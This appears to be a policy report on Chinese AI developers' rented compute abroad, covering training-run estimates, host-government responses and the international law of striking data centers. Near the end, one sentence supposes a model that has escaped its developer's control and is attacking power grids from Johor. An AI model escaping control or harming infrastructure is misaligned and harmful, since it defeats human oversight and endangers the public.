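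A cluster can run for a long time without replacement chips. Chip and memory faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training about 220 times in 54 days. If every one had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips in a year at that rate. The loss could be higher with Blackwell racks, which connect 72 chips so closely that one fault can idle several, but a lack of spares would not stop a training run that lasts a few months.

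Trouble paying could stop a large chip rental much sooner. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting 36,000 chips for 180 days would cost about $470 million, which is hard to pay without a bank noticing. Operators would have a strong reason to want the money, because Chinese companies are the dominant customers in Southeast Asia's rental market, according to Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. An operator that lost them might struggle to fill its data centers. But its lenders may be more cautious, as banks have reportedly already put loans on hold for projects with Chinese tenants.

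### How long would a run take?

A training run's duration is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the cluster actually performs each second. That rate is well below the chips' combined peak speed.

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the slower version of the B200 about 2,250 trillion. Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent of peak speed when training Llama 3, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption.

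At that rate, the 36,000 B200s in the Aolani plan would perform 3.24 × 10^19 operations a second (36,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4). Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take the Aolani chips about 180 days, while a cluster of 250,000 similar chips would need 26 days. The faster version of the chip would cut both times by a tenth.

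Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the largest training runs have probably grown since. If they kept growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, a frontier run in mid-2026 would need about 2.1 × 10^27 operations. At the other extreme, DeepSeek's efficient 2024 model, V3, took 2.8 million chip-hours.

| Cluster | Blackwell chips | Status when reported | V3-sized run | 5 × 10^26 operations | 2.1 × 10^27 operations |
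|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | Installed | 3 weeks | 7.7 years | 32 years |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | Contracted | 3 days | 14 months | 4.9 years |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 | Only planned | 1.5 days | 180 days | 2.1 years |
| ByteDance and Oracle, Johor | 250,000 | Forecast, shared cluster | 5 hours | 26 days | 108 days |

Only the last cluster could train a model at the 2026 frontier scale before the model was out of date. The others could still be valuable, because Chinese labs have built strong models with far less compute than their American competitors used.

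The two largest clusters are the least certain. Aolani's may never be built now that Nvidia has suspended shipments. Epoch AI's estimate for the DayOne site suggests that hardware on the forecast scale was in Johor by October, but it doesn't show how much of it ByteDance was using. With a quarter of the chips, ByteDance would need about 100 days for the Grok 4-sized run and 14 months for the larger one.

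These times also assume the developer uses the whole cluster for a single successful run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than the final training runs of models it released. A developer that had lost its clusters in China would also have to run its experiments on the surviving cluster. If experiments took half the chips, all the times in the table would double.

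### Does distance prevent training abroad?

Zakaria, whose ChinaTalk article estimated Chinese companies' overseas compute at about a million H100e, wrote in it that they probably couldn't use this compute for large-scale training "due to latency requirements." Latency is the delay before a message reaches the other end of a connection. A reader commented on the article that latency between China and an overseas data center shouldn't prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting data were probably the bigger barrier.

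Distance from China would do little to slow a training run inside one overseas cluster. The chips exchange results constantly, but over short cables inside the data center. The link to China carries commands, progress reports and occasional copies of the model. A round trip between Shanghai and Singapore takes at least 38 milliseconds, which an engineer typing commands would barely notice. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have carried out parts of their large training runs on offshore clusters with fast internal networks, comparable to those of leading American labs.

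Zakaria's warning makes more sense if it applies to combining many scattered clusters into one. Suppose a developer split the training of a trillion-parameter model between Johor and Japan. After each batch of data, the sites would have to exchange a correction for every parameter, about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, that would take at least 160 seconds, far longer than a batch normally takes to process. The link's limited capacity would be a bigger obstacle than its delay.

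Developers can reduce this traffic by letting each site work alone for longer. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a method in which sites exchange results only about once every 500 steps. They tested it on small models, and using it on a frontier run would take skill and reduce efficiency somewhat. A Chinese developer should therefore expect to use its largest surviving cluster for its main run and the smaller ones for experiments, fine-tuning and inference.

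Distance would matter even less for inference. A chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin an answer, so a user in Shanghai might not notice an extra 38 milliseconds. This would work only if the cables survived and the Chinese government let the traffic through.

### China's own limits on exporting data

Under the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law and 2024 rules from China's internet regulator, a company must pass a government security assessment before sending the personal information of more than a million people abroad in a year. For sensitive information, such as medical or financial records, the threshold is 10,000 people. Companies also need an assessment to send "important data" abroad, which officials define by its possible effects on national security, the economy or public health.

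These rules affect the first and largest stage of training a language model much less than later stages. The first stage uses mostly public text, code and data generated by other models, much of which developers can collect outside China. In later stages, a company may want to learn from millions of Chinese users' conversations or adapt a model to a hospital's records. Chinese law exempts anonymized data, but it is hard to remove every identifying detail from a conversation.

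If China lost its main data centers, Beijing could immediately waive its limits on sending data abroad, and would have good reason to. But a waiver would not recover data stored only in those centers. The rules could therefore do the most damage before an attack, by discouraging companies from keeping copies abroad. Backups in smaller Chinese facilities would reduce the loss, although engineers might again have to fly the data out on hard drives, as four did in March 2025.

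Running a model abroad for Chinese users raises the same issue, because their questions contain personal information. A company that moved its chatbot from Shanghai to Johor would continuously export its users' data. Beijing would have to approve this, and might do so for hospitals or banks before entertainment services.

### Competing uses for the surviving chips

Much of the overseas capacity would already be in use when an attack came. ByteDance needs chips to recommend videos to TikTok users outside China, and Alibaba rents computing power to foreign cloud customers. The companies could reassign many of these chips to training, but they would lose income from abroad at the same time as they lost much of their business at home.

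The attack would also create new demand for computing power abroad. Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that China's AI companies need about 431,000 H100e for inference. If they moved all of that work overseas, it would take up 42 percent of the roughly 1 million H100e that Zakaria thinks they can use there. If, for illustration, recommendations and foreign customers already used half of that capacity, only 8 percent, or about 80,000 H100e, would be left for training. In practice, companies would drop the less important services. Beijing might also order them to give priority to military or government work, if the operators and host countries allowed it.

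The November 2026 rule may change how developers divide their work. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of a December article by that research firm, Chinese labs may shift to training models in China and running them overseas. This would reverse the pattern Tom's Hardware described in 2025, in which companies trained models abroad and ran them in China on domestic chips. An attack confined to China would then do more damage to training, because fewer large runs would take place elsewhere.

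### Which developers would lose most?

DeepSeek would probably lose more than any other leading lab. By most accounts it trains in China, and there is no public evidence that it has a large cluster abroad. It would still have its published models, since people abroad have copies, but it would lack the means to train much larger ones. Huawei would be in a similar position, because its AI data centers are in China and the US blacklist makes it very hard for it to rent Nvidia chips elsewhere.

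Tencent falls in the middle because it has a large contract in Japan, but that contract depends on one operator in a country allied with the United States. Two sources told Reuters that Tencent might move as much as half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia chips to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Moving half would leave Tencent less exposed to US rules but more exposed to an attack on China.

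Alibaba trains models abroad and has its own cloud business there, so it could continue much of its research. But its commercial loss would be severe. A consultant quoted by ABC News said a significant part of its AI cloud revenue comes from China. Alibaba would have to rebuild services for thousands of Chinese companies on far fewer chips.

ByteDance would probably lose a smaller share of its training capacity than any other Chinese developer. It has the largest reported clusters abroad, more than one supplier, and a big foreign business that could pay some of the rent. It would still lose everything it runs in China, including its Chinese video and chatbot services.

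The outlook for Moonshot and Z.AI, another Beijing developer, is less clear. Moonshot has said that losing overseas compute could double the time between its major releases, and AsiaOne reports that Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model after the November restrictions. Both evidently depend on chips abroad, which an attack confined to China would not damage. But they are small customers compared with ByteDance, and an operator short of working chips might serve ByteDance first.

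### How long could each site serve Chinese users?

An attacker on good terms with Washington, or Washington itself, would probably ask operators to cut off Chinese customers as soon as the attack began. The speed of the cutoff would depend on who ran the site and who had made the chips. The times below are rough judgments based on US law, operators' incentives and hardware failure rates.

| Operator and chips | Known scale | If the operator cooperates | If the operator refuses |
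|---|---|---|---|
| US operator, US chips (Oracle in Johor) | Up to 250,000 chips, forecast | Hours to days | Days to weeks, until a US order takes effect |
| Local operator, US chips (Datasection in Japan) | Up to 15,000 chips contracted | Days | Many months, perhaps two years |
| Chinese owner, Chinese chips | A few thousand chips at most | Unlikely to cooperate | Years, unless the host government intervenes |

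Patel and colleagues argue that the United States can cut Chinese labs off from rented chips "almost instantly". That is true for Oracle, because the president has emergency powers to stop American companies from dealing with foreign customers, and Oracle has too much business in the United States to defy an order, though separating ByteDance's accounts from those of other customers might take a little time.

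The claim is much weaker for a local operator, which Washington could threaten but not command. Most operators would probably give in anyway. Nanos and colleagues note that data center companies with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips more than two months before the US license deadline. An operator that refused could keep most of its chips working for a year or two, but its software would gradually become outdated.

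A Chinese-owned site with Huawei chips would need neither Nvidia nor an American cloud company. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. That gives Washington a legal basis for punishing the site's partners but no way to turn off the chips. Such a site could run for years, but the known ones are far too small to replace the compute China would have lost. New Ascends would have to come from factories that could not meet demand even before the attack.

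Some Chinese-owned sites may have American chips. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies used subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia to buy restricted Nvidia hardware until BIS issued its guidance in May 2026. These sites would get no new chips or support from Nvidia, and neither would a local operator that defied Washington, but Chinese owners would have much less reason than a local operator to obey. The size of these purchases is unclear, but if any of the sites are large, they could be the most durable source of advanced compute for Chinese developers.

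The cluster that could train a frontier model fastest is therefore also the one Washington could shut off most easily. If Oracle closed ByteDance's accounts after a week, ByteDance would have completed about a quarter of a 26-day run, and it would keep that work only if it had copied the latest version of the model elsewhere. Tencent's cluster in Japan might stay available longer, but it would need 14 months for the same run. It would need only three days for a run the size of DeepSeek's V3, and might well finish before the Japanese or US government decided how to respond.

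## Would host governments shut off Chinese users in a crisis?

Japan would probably shut off Chinese users if war broke out between the United States and China, and Singapore might. Malaysia, where the largest known clusters are, would be more likely to delay and negotiate. These are judgments based on each country's interests and its behavior in smaller disputes, because there is no public record of a host government ordering an operator to disconnect a Chinese AI developer. Host governments have so far acted almost entirely on chips that may have been shipped to China, and have done very little about Chinese customers using chips that remain in the host country.

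### What a host government can do

A host government has direct legal authority over the building, the machines and the operator's staff, which Washington usually lacks. It could use that authority against a Chinese customer in several ways, but most are slow or would affect other customers too. The speeds below are rough judgments.

| Power | Speed | Effect on a Chinese user | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
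| Export permits | Immediate at the border, once the rule exists | None if the chips stay | Malaysia, since July 2025 |
| Import licenses | Days or weeks to introduce | Blocks new and replacement chips | Malaysia has none for AI chips |
| Advice to operators | Days | Depends on the operator | Malaysia, November 2026 |
| Operating licenses and site approvals | Months if the operator appeals | Could close the whole site | Singapore's near-freeze on new sites, 2019 to 2022 |
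| Electricity supply | Hours after a lawful order | Stops every customer at the site | No known use because of a site's customers |
| Search and seizure | Days for a search, years for a trial | Stops any machines that police take | Indonesia's raid on a Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Emergency powers | Days | As broad as the government chooses | No known use against a data center |

The most precise measure would be to order data centers to close Chinese customers' accounts, but the government would have to know who those customers were. Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips or require data centers to disclose their end users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the government is considering a law that would let it monitor data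 centers and their use of advanced chips. Until it has one, officials would depend on what operators chose to tell them. The government could cut a data center's electricity without knowing who its customers were, but this could also shut down other users in the same building, such as a Malaysian bank.

Getting legal authority would probably not be the main cause of delay. Malaysia proclaimed an emergency in January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and within days issued an ordinance that let officials take temporary possession of buildings and equipment. Singapore has a standing law for requisitioning private property for defense. A government that wanted to shut off a cluster could find a way to do it within a week, but it is much harder to say whether it would want to.

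### Malaysia's response to US pressure

The trade ministry has not published a result from its inquiry into the four engineers who brought hard drives to Malaysia in March 2025. About a month after the case became public, the ministry began requiring anyone sending US-made AI chips out of the country to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice. The permit rule would not have stopped the engineers, because the chips they rented never left Malaysia. It is useful against smuggling, but ByteDance could train a model in Johor without breaking it.

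Malaysia was slow to act on Megaspeed but then moved quickly. On November 10, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. By November 19, other enforcement agencies were to help with the review (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

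On November 24, hours after the US blacklisting, Malaysia's investment agency prepared a notice advising every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven listed companies. Tan reports in The Business Times that only two of the seven, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian.

The Malaysian notice goes further than the US blacklist, which restricts supplies to Megaspeed, because the advice would also take away the company's buildings. If YTL followed it, Alibaba could lose access to the chips that Speedmatrix reportedly ran for it there. The advice is not an order, though, and it applies to named companies that the United States had already accused. It does not cover ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba as customers of other providers.

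Johari has said operators should comply with the new US rule, but the government has been slower to say how it would help enforce it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia first asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they affect services to third parties. On December 1, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had also asked for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, because it lacked the records to enforce the controls itself (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The request is reasonable, but it also gives Malaysia a reason to delay enforcement.

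In an interview published on November 24, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said it was fair for Washington to forbid an American company to export to China, and that Malaysia would observe such a condition. He said this would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). A week later, he told parliament that Malaysia would reject any condition that kept Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying that Malaysia has "no other choice" but to accept the American conditions if it wants its chip industry to advance.

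Anwar's remarks suggest that he would let Oracle obey a US order to close ByteDance's accounts in Johor. He would probably be much less willing to order a Malaysian operator to do the same. But he was talking mainly about factories and exports, so we can't be sure what he would do about a rented cluster.

### Singapore and the other hosts

Singapore has been more willing than Malaysia to pursue criminal cases, but only for offenses under its own law. Some of the charges it has brought over server purchases carry up to 20 years in prison. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, police began their investigation without a request from any other country. In June 2025 they impounded the passport of Alice Huang, one of seven people under investigation, and kept it for eight months. The other six have stayed outside Singapore since the investigation began. Singapore could hold a suspect within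 a day, but after 21 months it still had not found out where the servers went.

Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls itself, but the ministry says it does not condone companies using their association with the country to evade them "through fraud or dishonest practices". A Chinese developer that openly rents chips under its own name is not committing fraud, so Singapore's stated policy would give it no reason to shut that developer off.

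Singapore may let the United States do more of the chip export enforcement itself. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that the two governments were working out a mechanism so that "America can do its own enforcement", as Wong Pei Ting (2026) reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. BIS's voluntary inspection at Megaspeed in June 2025 is a small precedent. Washington could use regular inspections to learn where the chips are, but it would still need an operator or the Singapore government to switch off a customer.

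Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in 2026 as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested, and they found server racks without their AI chips. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, also reports that Indonesia was reviewing the November rule and asking companies how it would affect them. Closing a cluster that an Indonesian telecom company legally operates for a Chinese customer, as Indosat does for INF Tech, would be a much bigger step than raiding an office in search of missing chips.

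Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, also focused on smuggling, promising closer scrutiny of companies that might send American chips to China, "especially data centers".

The Japanese government has taken no known action against Tencent's rental of compute from Datasection, even though the deal became public during a dispute with China over Taiwan. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for Japan to use force alongside an ally. Beijing responded with economic pressure. If Japan tolerated the deal throughout that dispute, political tension alone may not be enough to make it act.

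In the Gulf, the clearest precedent is G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. Under American pressure, it sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both want far more American chips than they have, and they would risk losing access to them by protecting a Chinese tenant.

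### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia approved about RM350 billion (roughly $85 billion) of investment in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign source, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore provided about RM38 billion each, according to Mustaffa. The American lead may be smaller than it looks, because money from Singapore can include investment by companies with Chinese origins, such as DayOne. Some of the approved projects may also never go ahead.

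American chips matter more than the American share of the investment, because without them a new AI data center in Johor has little to offer any customer, Chinese or not. Data centers accounted for 43.9 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming projects had stopped, and one said that no lender would lend to a company once the United States began investigating it. An operator might therefore drop a Chinese customer to keep its own bank financing, even without an order from the Malaysian government.

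Malaysia's older semiconductor industry is also exposed. Its factories package and test chips for companies around the world and employ far more people than data centers do. On December 6, Anwar sent two ministers to ask chipmakers how the restrictions would affect them, saying tens of thousands of workers could suffer. He also cited RM100 billion in exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

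Cutting off Chinese customers would be expensive. Industry estimates suggest they account for about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity. Nvidia limits its cloud partners to 49 percent Chinese business, so even a partner that respects the limit could lose nearly half its business. YTL's power company, which owns its data centers, lost an eighth of its market value in less than a week over investors' fears about a single tenant, Megaspeed.

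China has also been Malaysia's largest trading partner since 2009 and could retaliate in industries unrelated to AI. Anwar said in the November interview that China had raised no concerns about Malaysia's arrangements with the United States. But a year earlier, China's commerce ministry had publicly objected to parts of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States.

Compensation could make a host government more willing to shut off Chinese users. Anwar said Malaysia would ask foreign investors to pay if they wanted its government's help in protecting supply chains. Six months of lost rent on a cluster like the one Aolani planned would be roughly $470 million, which is a lot for an operator but little for a government considering war. But compensation would not protect Malaysia from Chinese retaliation, which might cost it much more.

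### Security ties

The host governments' response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is better evidence of what they would do than their formal alliances, which are a poor guide. After the invasion, they had to decide whether to join economic measures that the UN Security Council had not ordered.

| Host country | Security ties | Imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | US treaty ally, hosts US forces | Yes |
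| Singapore | Five Power Defence Arrangements, gives US forces access to bases | Yes |
| Malaysia | Five Power Defence Arrangements | No |
| Thailand | US treaty ally | No |
| Indonesia | Non-aligned | No |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | US security partners, host US forces | No |

The Five Power Defence Arrangements would not require Malaysia to act against a Chinese company during a war over Taiwan. Under the 1971 arrangements, Malaysia, Singapore, Britain, Australia and New Zealand promise to consult one another if anyone attacks or threatens Malaysia or Singapore. The United States is not a member.

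Thailand has a treaty with the United States but did not sanction Russia, while Singapore, which has no such treaty, restricted exports of electronics and computers to Russia. Japan went further and barred its companies from providing some services to Russia, including engineering and consulting. Japan's ban is the closest precedent for cutting off rented computing power, which is also a service.

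### Is Malaysia a "compute neutral"?

Seer and Tseng, in *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, argue that Malaysia's choices about AI infrastructure will determine whether US export controls work. They call Malaysia a "compute neutral", a country in neither the Western nor the Chinese camp whose cooperation both want. They work with DSET, a think tank funded by Taiwan's government, which has an interest in limiting China's access to chips.

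Their argument is strongest for smuggling. American officials can trace a server to a Malaysian port, but they need Malaysian customs and police to find out where it went next. Seer and Tseng also saw that controls on where chips go would have gaps unless they also covered who used them. They propose a partnership in which data centers would disclose their suppliers and final customers. These disclosures would give the Malaysian government the information it now lacks to shut off users selectively.

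The argument is weaker for new chips. Seer and Tseng wrote before the November 2026 rule, which lets Washington refuse a license because a data center has Chinese customers. Nvidia then suspended server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries without needing Malaysia's agreement. Chinese companies can also rent compute in Japan and elsewhere, so Malaysia alone could not cut off all their access abroad.

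Malaysia has not been entirely neutral, either. When US and Chinese demands over advanced chips have conflicted, it has usually given Washington part of what it wanted while keeping its Chinese customers and investors. Seer and Tseng note that Malaysia signed several agreements with China in April 2025, but a month later, after BIS issued new guidance on Huawei chips, it distanced itself from a plan to use them. In 2026, it also accepted the US conditions on American companies.

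Malaysia's influence would be greatest over chips that local operators are already running, because Washington cannot switch those off directly. Malaysia's decision on whether to cut off Chinese users would therefore matter more in a sudden crisis than in a long peacetime contest, when US control over new chips has time to take effect.

### From pressure to war

Based on the record, we can predict fairly confidently that in peacetime host governments will investigate smuggling, act against companies that Washington names and let American suppliers follow American rules, but avoid a general ban on Chinese customers. Ariffin (2026), in *US chip curbs*, reports that Malaysia wants further clarification before it implements controls and will remain open to Chinese investment. Anwar is also seeking a common position among Southeast Asian governments, which could make it harder for Washington to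 pressure them individually.

A crisis before any fighting, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, would leave much less time. Malaysia first said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, then took two weeks to advise every operator to avoid it, and the case involved two Malaysian companies with little political importance. A decision about ByteDance or Alibaba would be harder. Delay would favor the Chinese users, who could keep training models until someone stopped them. In two weeks, Tencent's cluster in Japan could complete four training runs the size of DeepSeek V3's, and the forecast ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor could complete half of a run the size of Grok 4's.

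Washington could shorten the delay by giving hosts the names of operators and customers in advance. Its record of sharing information is poor, judging by how little help Singapore says it got with its server investigation. If the United States waited until a crisis to share what it knew, host governments would have to check the information while also deciding whether to risk a break with China.

There is no direct precedent for how host governments would act in an open war. Russia is a much smaller trading partner than China for every country in the table, so cutting off exports to it was cheaper. A war would also disrupt trade with China whatever host governments did, so the threat of losing that trade might no longer deter them from shutting off Chinese users. Some might do so just to keep their own territory from becoming a target.

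Much could depend on who started the war. Singapore said it sanctioned Russia to defend the principle that one country must not invade another. If China attacked first, that principle might support cutting off Chinese companies, although it may not cover Taiwan, which Singapore does not recognize as a state. If the United States bombed data centers in China to stop a future AI system, the same principle would count against Washington. Malaysia and Singapore would then have a strong reason to refuse if the United States needed them to close the remaining clusters.

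## Would it be lawful to attack a data center in a neutral country?

In peacetime, bombing a data center in Malaysia because a Chinese company was training a powerful model there would almost certainly violate the UN Charter, since none of the usual exceptions fits. In a war, an attack could be lawful if the data center was doing military work for China and Malaysia had refused to stop it, but several rules would apply, and states disagree about some of them.

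An attack would be lawful only if the attacker may use force in the host country at all and the data center itself is a lawful target. A state that is defending itself can still choose an illegal target, and finding a military target in another country doesn't give a state the right to attack that country.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Firing a missile at a cluster in Johor would be a use of force on Malaysian territory, regardless of who was renting the chips. Most lawyers think the ban covers armed force but not economic pressure, so the United States can refuse to license chips for a Malaysian operator without raising the same legal problem.

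The ban on threats matters for MAIM, which works only if governments expect attacks on their AI projects. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using that force would be unlawful. A government that threatened to bomb data centers in Malaysia unless the country expelled its Chinese AI customers could therefore break the law even if it never attacked. A general remark that AI projects are easy to sabotage is harder to classify, because it isn't aimed at a particular state.

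The Charter allows force in two cases. The Security Council can authorize it, but China is a permanent member and would veto an attack on its own companies' computing power. Article 51 also preserves a state's right to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", but the defender may use only as much force as it needs to stop the attack.

People have long argued about how early a state may act in self-defense. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into New York State and burned the *Caroline*, a privately owned steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers still use Webster's test to decide whether an attack is imminent enough to justify striking first. The case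 also resembles an attack on a Malaysian data center, because the boat was private property in a country that was not at war with Britain.

Some governments, including the American and British ones, interpret "imminent" more loosely. They consider whether a state would lose its last good chance to stop an attack by waiting. Even under this interpretation, somebody must be preparing to attack. A training run gives the developer's government, at most, a capability that it might use later, so destroying the cluster would be preventive.

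### What the Security Council decided about Osirak

Israel made a last-chance argument when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981. It said that Iraq wanted the reactor for nuclear weapons, and that Israel had to attack before the reactor started up because a later strike could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

The Security Council rejected Israel's case twelve days later. Its *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress. It noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections of its nuclear activities and that the inspectors had found nothing wrong with its compliance. It also recognized every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The UN's record of *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* shows a vote of 15 to 0, with the United States and China both in favor.

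The resolution is strong evidence that preventive attacks are illegal, but it doesn't show that every government considers them illegal in all circumstances. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States had voted for it only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. It justified this as collective self-defense with Israel, which was already fighting Iran.

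An attack on a Malaysian cluster would in most respects be harder to defend than Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor. Iraq owned the reactor and had been formally at war with Israel since 1948, whereas the cluster would belong to a company in a country that had no dispute with the attacker. No international agency inspects AI projects, so nobody could certify that the work was peaceful. This would give the attacker one better argument than Israel had, although a lack of inspections is not an armed attack.

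### Host consent

The host government could remove the sovereignty problem by agreeing to the operation. Under Article 20 of the UN International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, valid consent makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, within whatever limits the consenting state sets. Only the government can consent, not an operator such as Aolani. The consent must also be genuine, so it would not be valid if the attacker obtained it by threatening force.

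A government willing to let someone bomb a data center could instead cut its power without destroying the building. Governments are therefore more likely to consent to smaller operations, such as an inspection or help disabling servers that an operator refuses to switch off. Singapore's plan to let the United States do some of its own chip enforcement there depends on this kind of consent.

### The "unable or unwilling" doctrine

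Some states claim a right to use force in another country without its consent when an armed group is attacking them from there and that country is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States used this argument to justify its strikes on the Islamic State in Syria. Deeks's *Unwilling or Unable*, the main academic statement of the test, describes it as a traditional requirement of international law but reports almost no discussion of what the test requires.

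Deeks looked for guidance in neutrality law, which has a similar rule for wars between states. Opinio Juris' *Ashley Deeks' Problematic Defense of the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (2011) objects that this is only an analogy, since neutrality law doesn't govern force against armed groups. The objection is serious because a practice can be sensible without being law.

In February 2021, Mexico held an informal meeting of the Security Council at which 34 states spoke, including Mexico. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) sorts their positions into groups.

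| Position on force against an armed group in another country | States |
|---|---|
| The host must consent | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka |
| Lawful without consent if the host has completely lost control of the area | Austria |
| Lawful without consent on broader grounds | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Netherlands, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States |
| Unclear or in between | France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, St. Vincent and the Grenadines |
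| Gave no clear answer | 13 others |

Mexico's ambassador, de la Fuente, who chaired the meeting, reported in the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico* (2021) that there was "no common view". Scholars disagree too. The three scholars whom Marxsen and Peters introduce in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* reach different answers, and one considers self-defense on the territory of an "innocent" state unlawful. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, treats the doctrine as one of several competing approaches. Another approach depends on whether the host is itself responsible for the armed group's attack.

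Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan did not speak at the meeting. Of the five countries singled out in the November 2026 chip rule, only Brazil spoke, and it rejected the doctrine. China also opposed using force "arbitrarily in the name of 'preventive self-defence'", and it could cite that position if someone attacked a cluster abroad.

### Could a commercial lease trigger the doctrine?

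An ordinary lease of data center capacity could not justify an attack, even according to supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. *Striking Hamas in Qatar*, a Just Security analysis of Israel's September 2025 attack on Hamas leaders in Doha, was written by a longtime supporter and sets out the doctrine's conditions. An organized armed group must be carrying out an armed attack or be about to. The host state must be failing to stop the group's activities on its territory, and the victim state must normally have demanded that it act. The victim state may then strike only people or things connected to the armed attack.

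ByteDance is not an armed group and does not commit an armed attack by training a model. States have a duty not to let people on their territory commit crimes against other states, but Malaysia does not breach this duty by allowing a company to rent chips legally. Malaysia would also not be "unable" to stop the training, because it could order the data center's power shut off.

The Doha strike failed the test even though Hamas was fighting Israel at the time. Israel had apparently not recently demanded that Qatar expel the Hamas leaders, and it was negotiating with them through Qatari officials. Lawfare adds that Israel did not show that Qatar had let Hamas mount attacks from Qatari territory. The BBC's *US joins UN Security Council condemnation of Israeli strikes on Qatar* reports that all 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike in a statement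 that did not name Israel.

A victim can skip the demand if a warning would ruin the operation, for instance by letting a terrorist leader escape. An attacker might argue that secrecy was also essential for a strike on a data center, because the developer could quickly send a finished model to China. That argument would excuse skipping the demand, but there would still be no armed attack to justify the strike.

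The doctrine could become relevant if someone used the cluster to launch cyberattacks that killed people or destroyed equipment on a large scale. If the Chinese government was responsible, the victim would be defending itself against another state and would have little need for a doctrine about armed groups. The case would be harder if a model had escaped its developer's control and was attacking power grids from Johor, because lawyers have not settled whether software acting alone can commit an "armed attack". In practice, the host country would have every reason to switch the model off.

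Chinese companies also rent chips in the United States, so if a lease were enough to justify bombing a data center in Johor, it would also justify bombing one in Virginia. American lawyers would reject that conclusion. *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* (Opinio Juris, 2026) raises this concern about consistency by asking whether such doctrines work the same way for politically weaker states as for powerful ones.

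### When does neutrality law begin?

Neutrality law applies only during an armed conflict between states. It protects neutral states from the fighting and in return requires them to stay out of it. If there is no such conflict, Malaysia is not legally neutral, and its protection comes from the UN Charter.

Under the 1907 Hague Convention III (text reproduced by Salem Press), a state of war takes effect for a neutral power when it receives notice, or earlier if it clearly knew about the war. Modern wars seldom begin with a declaration, and lawyers now look for actual fighting between states. A missile attack on data centers in China would count as fighting, and Malaysia would then be neutral from the first day unless it joined the war.

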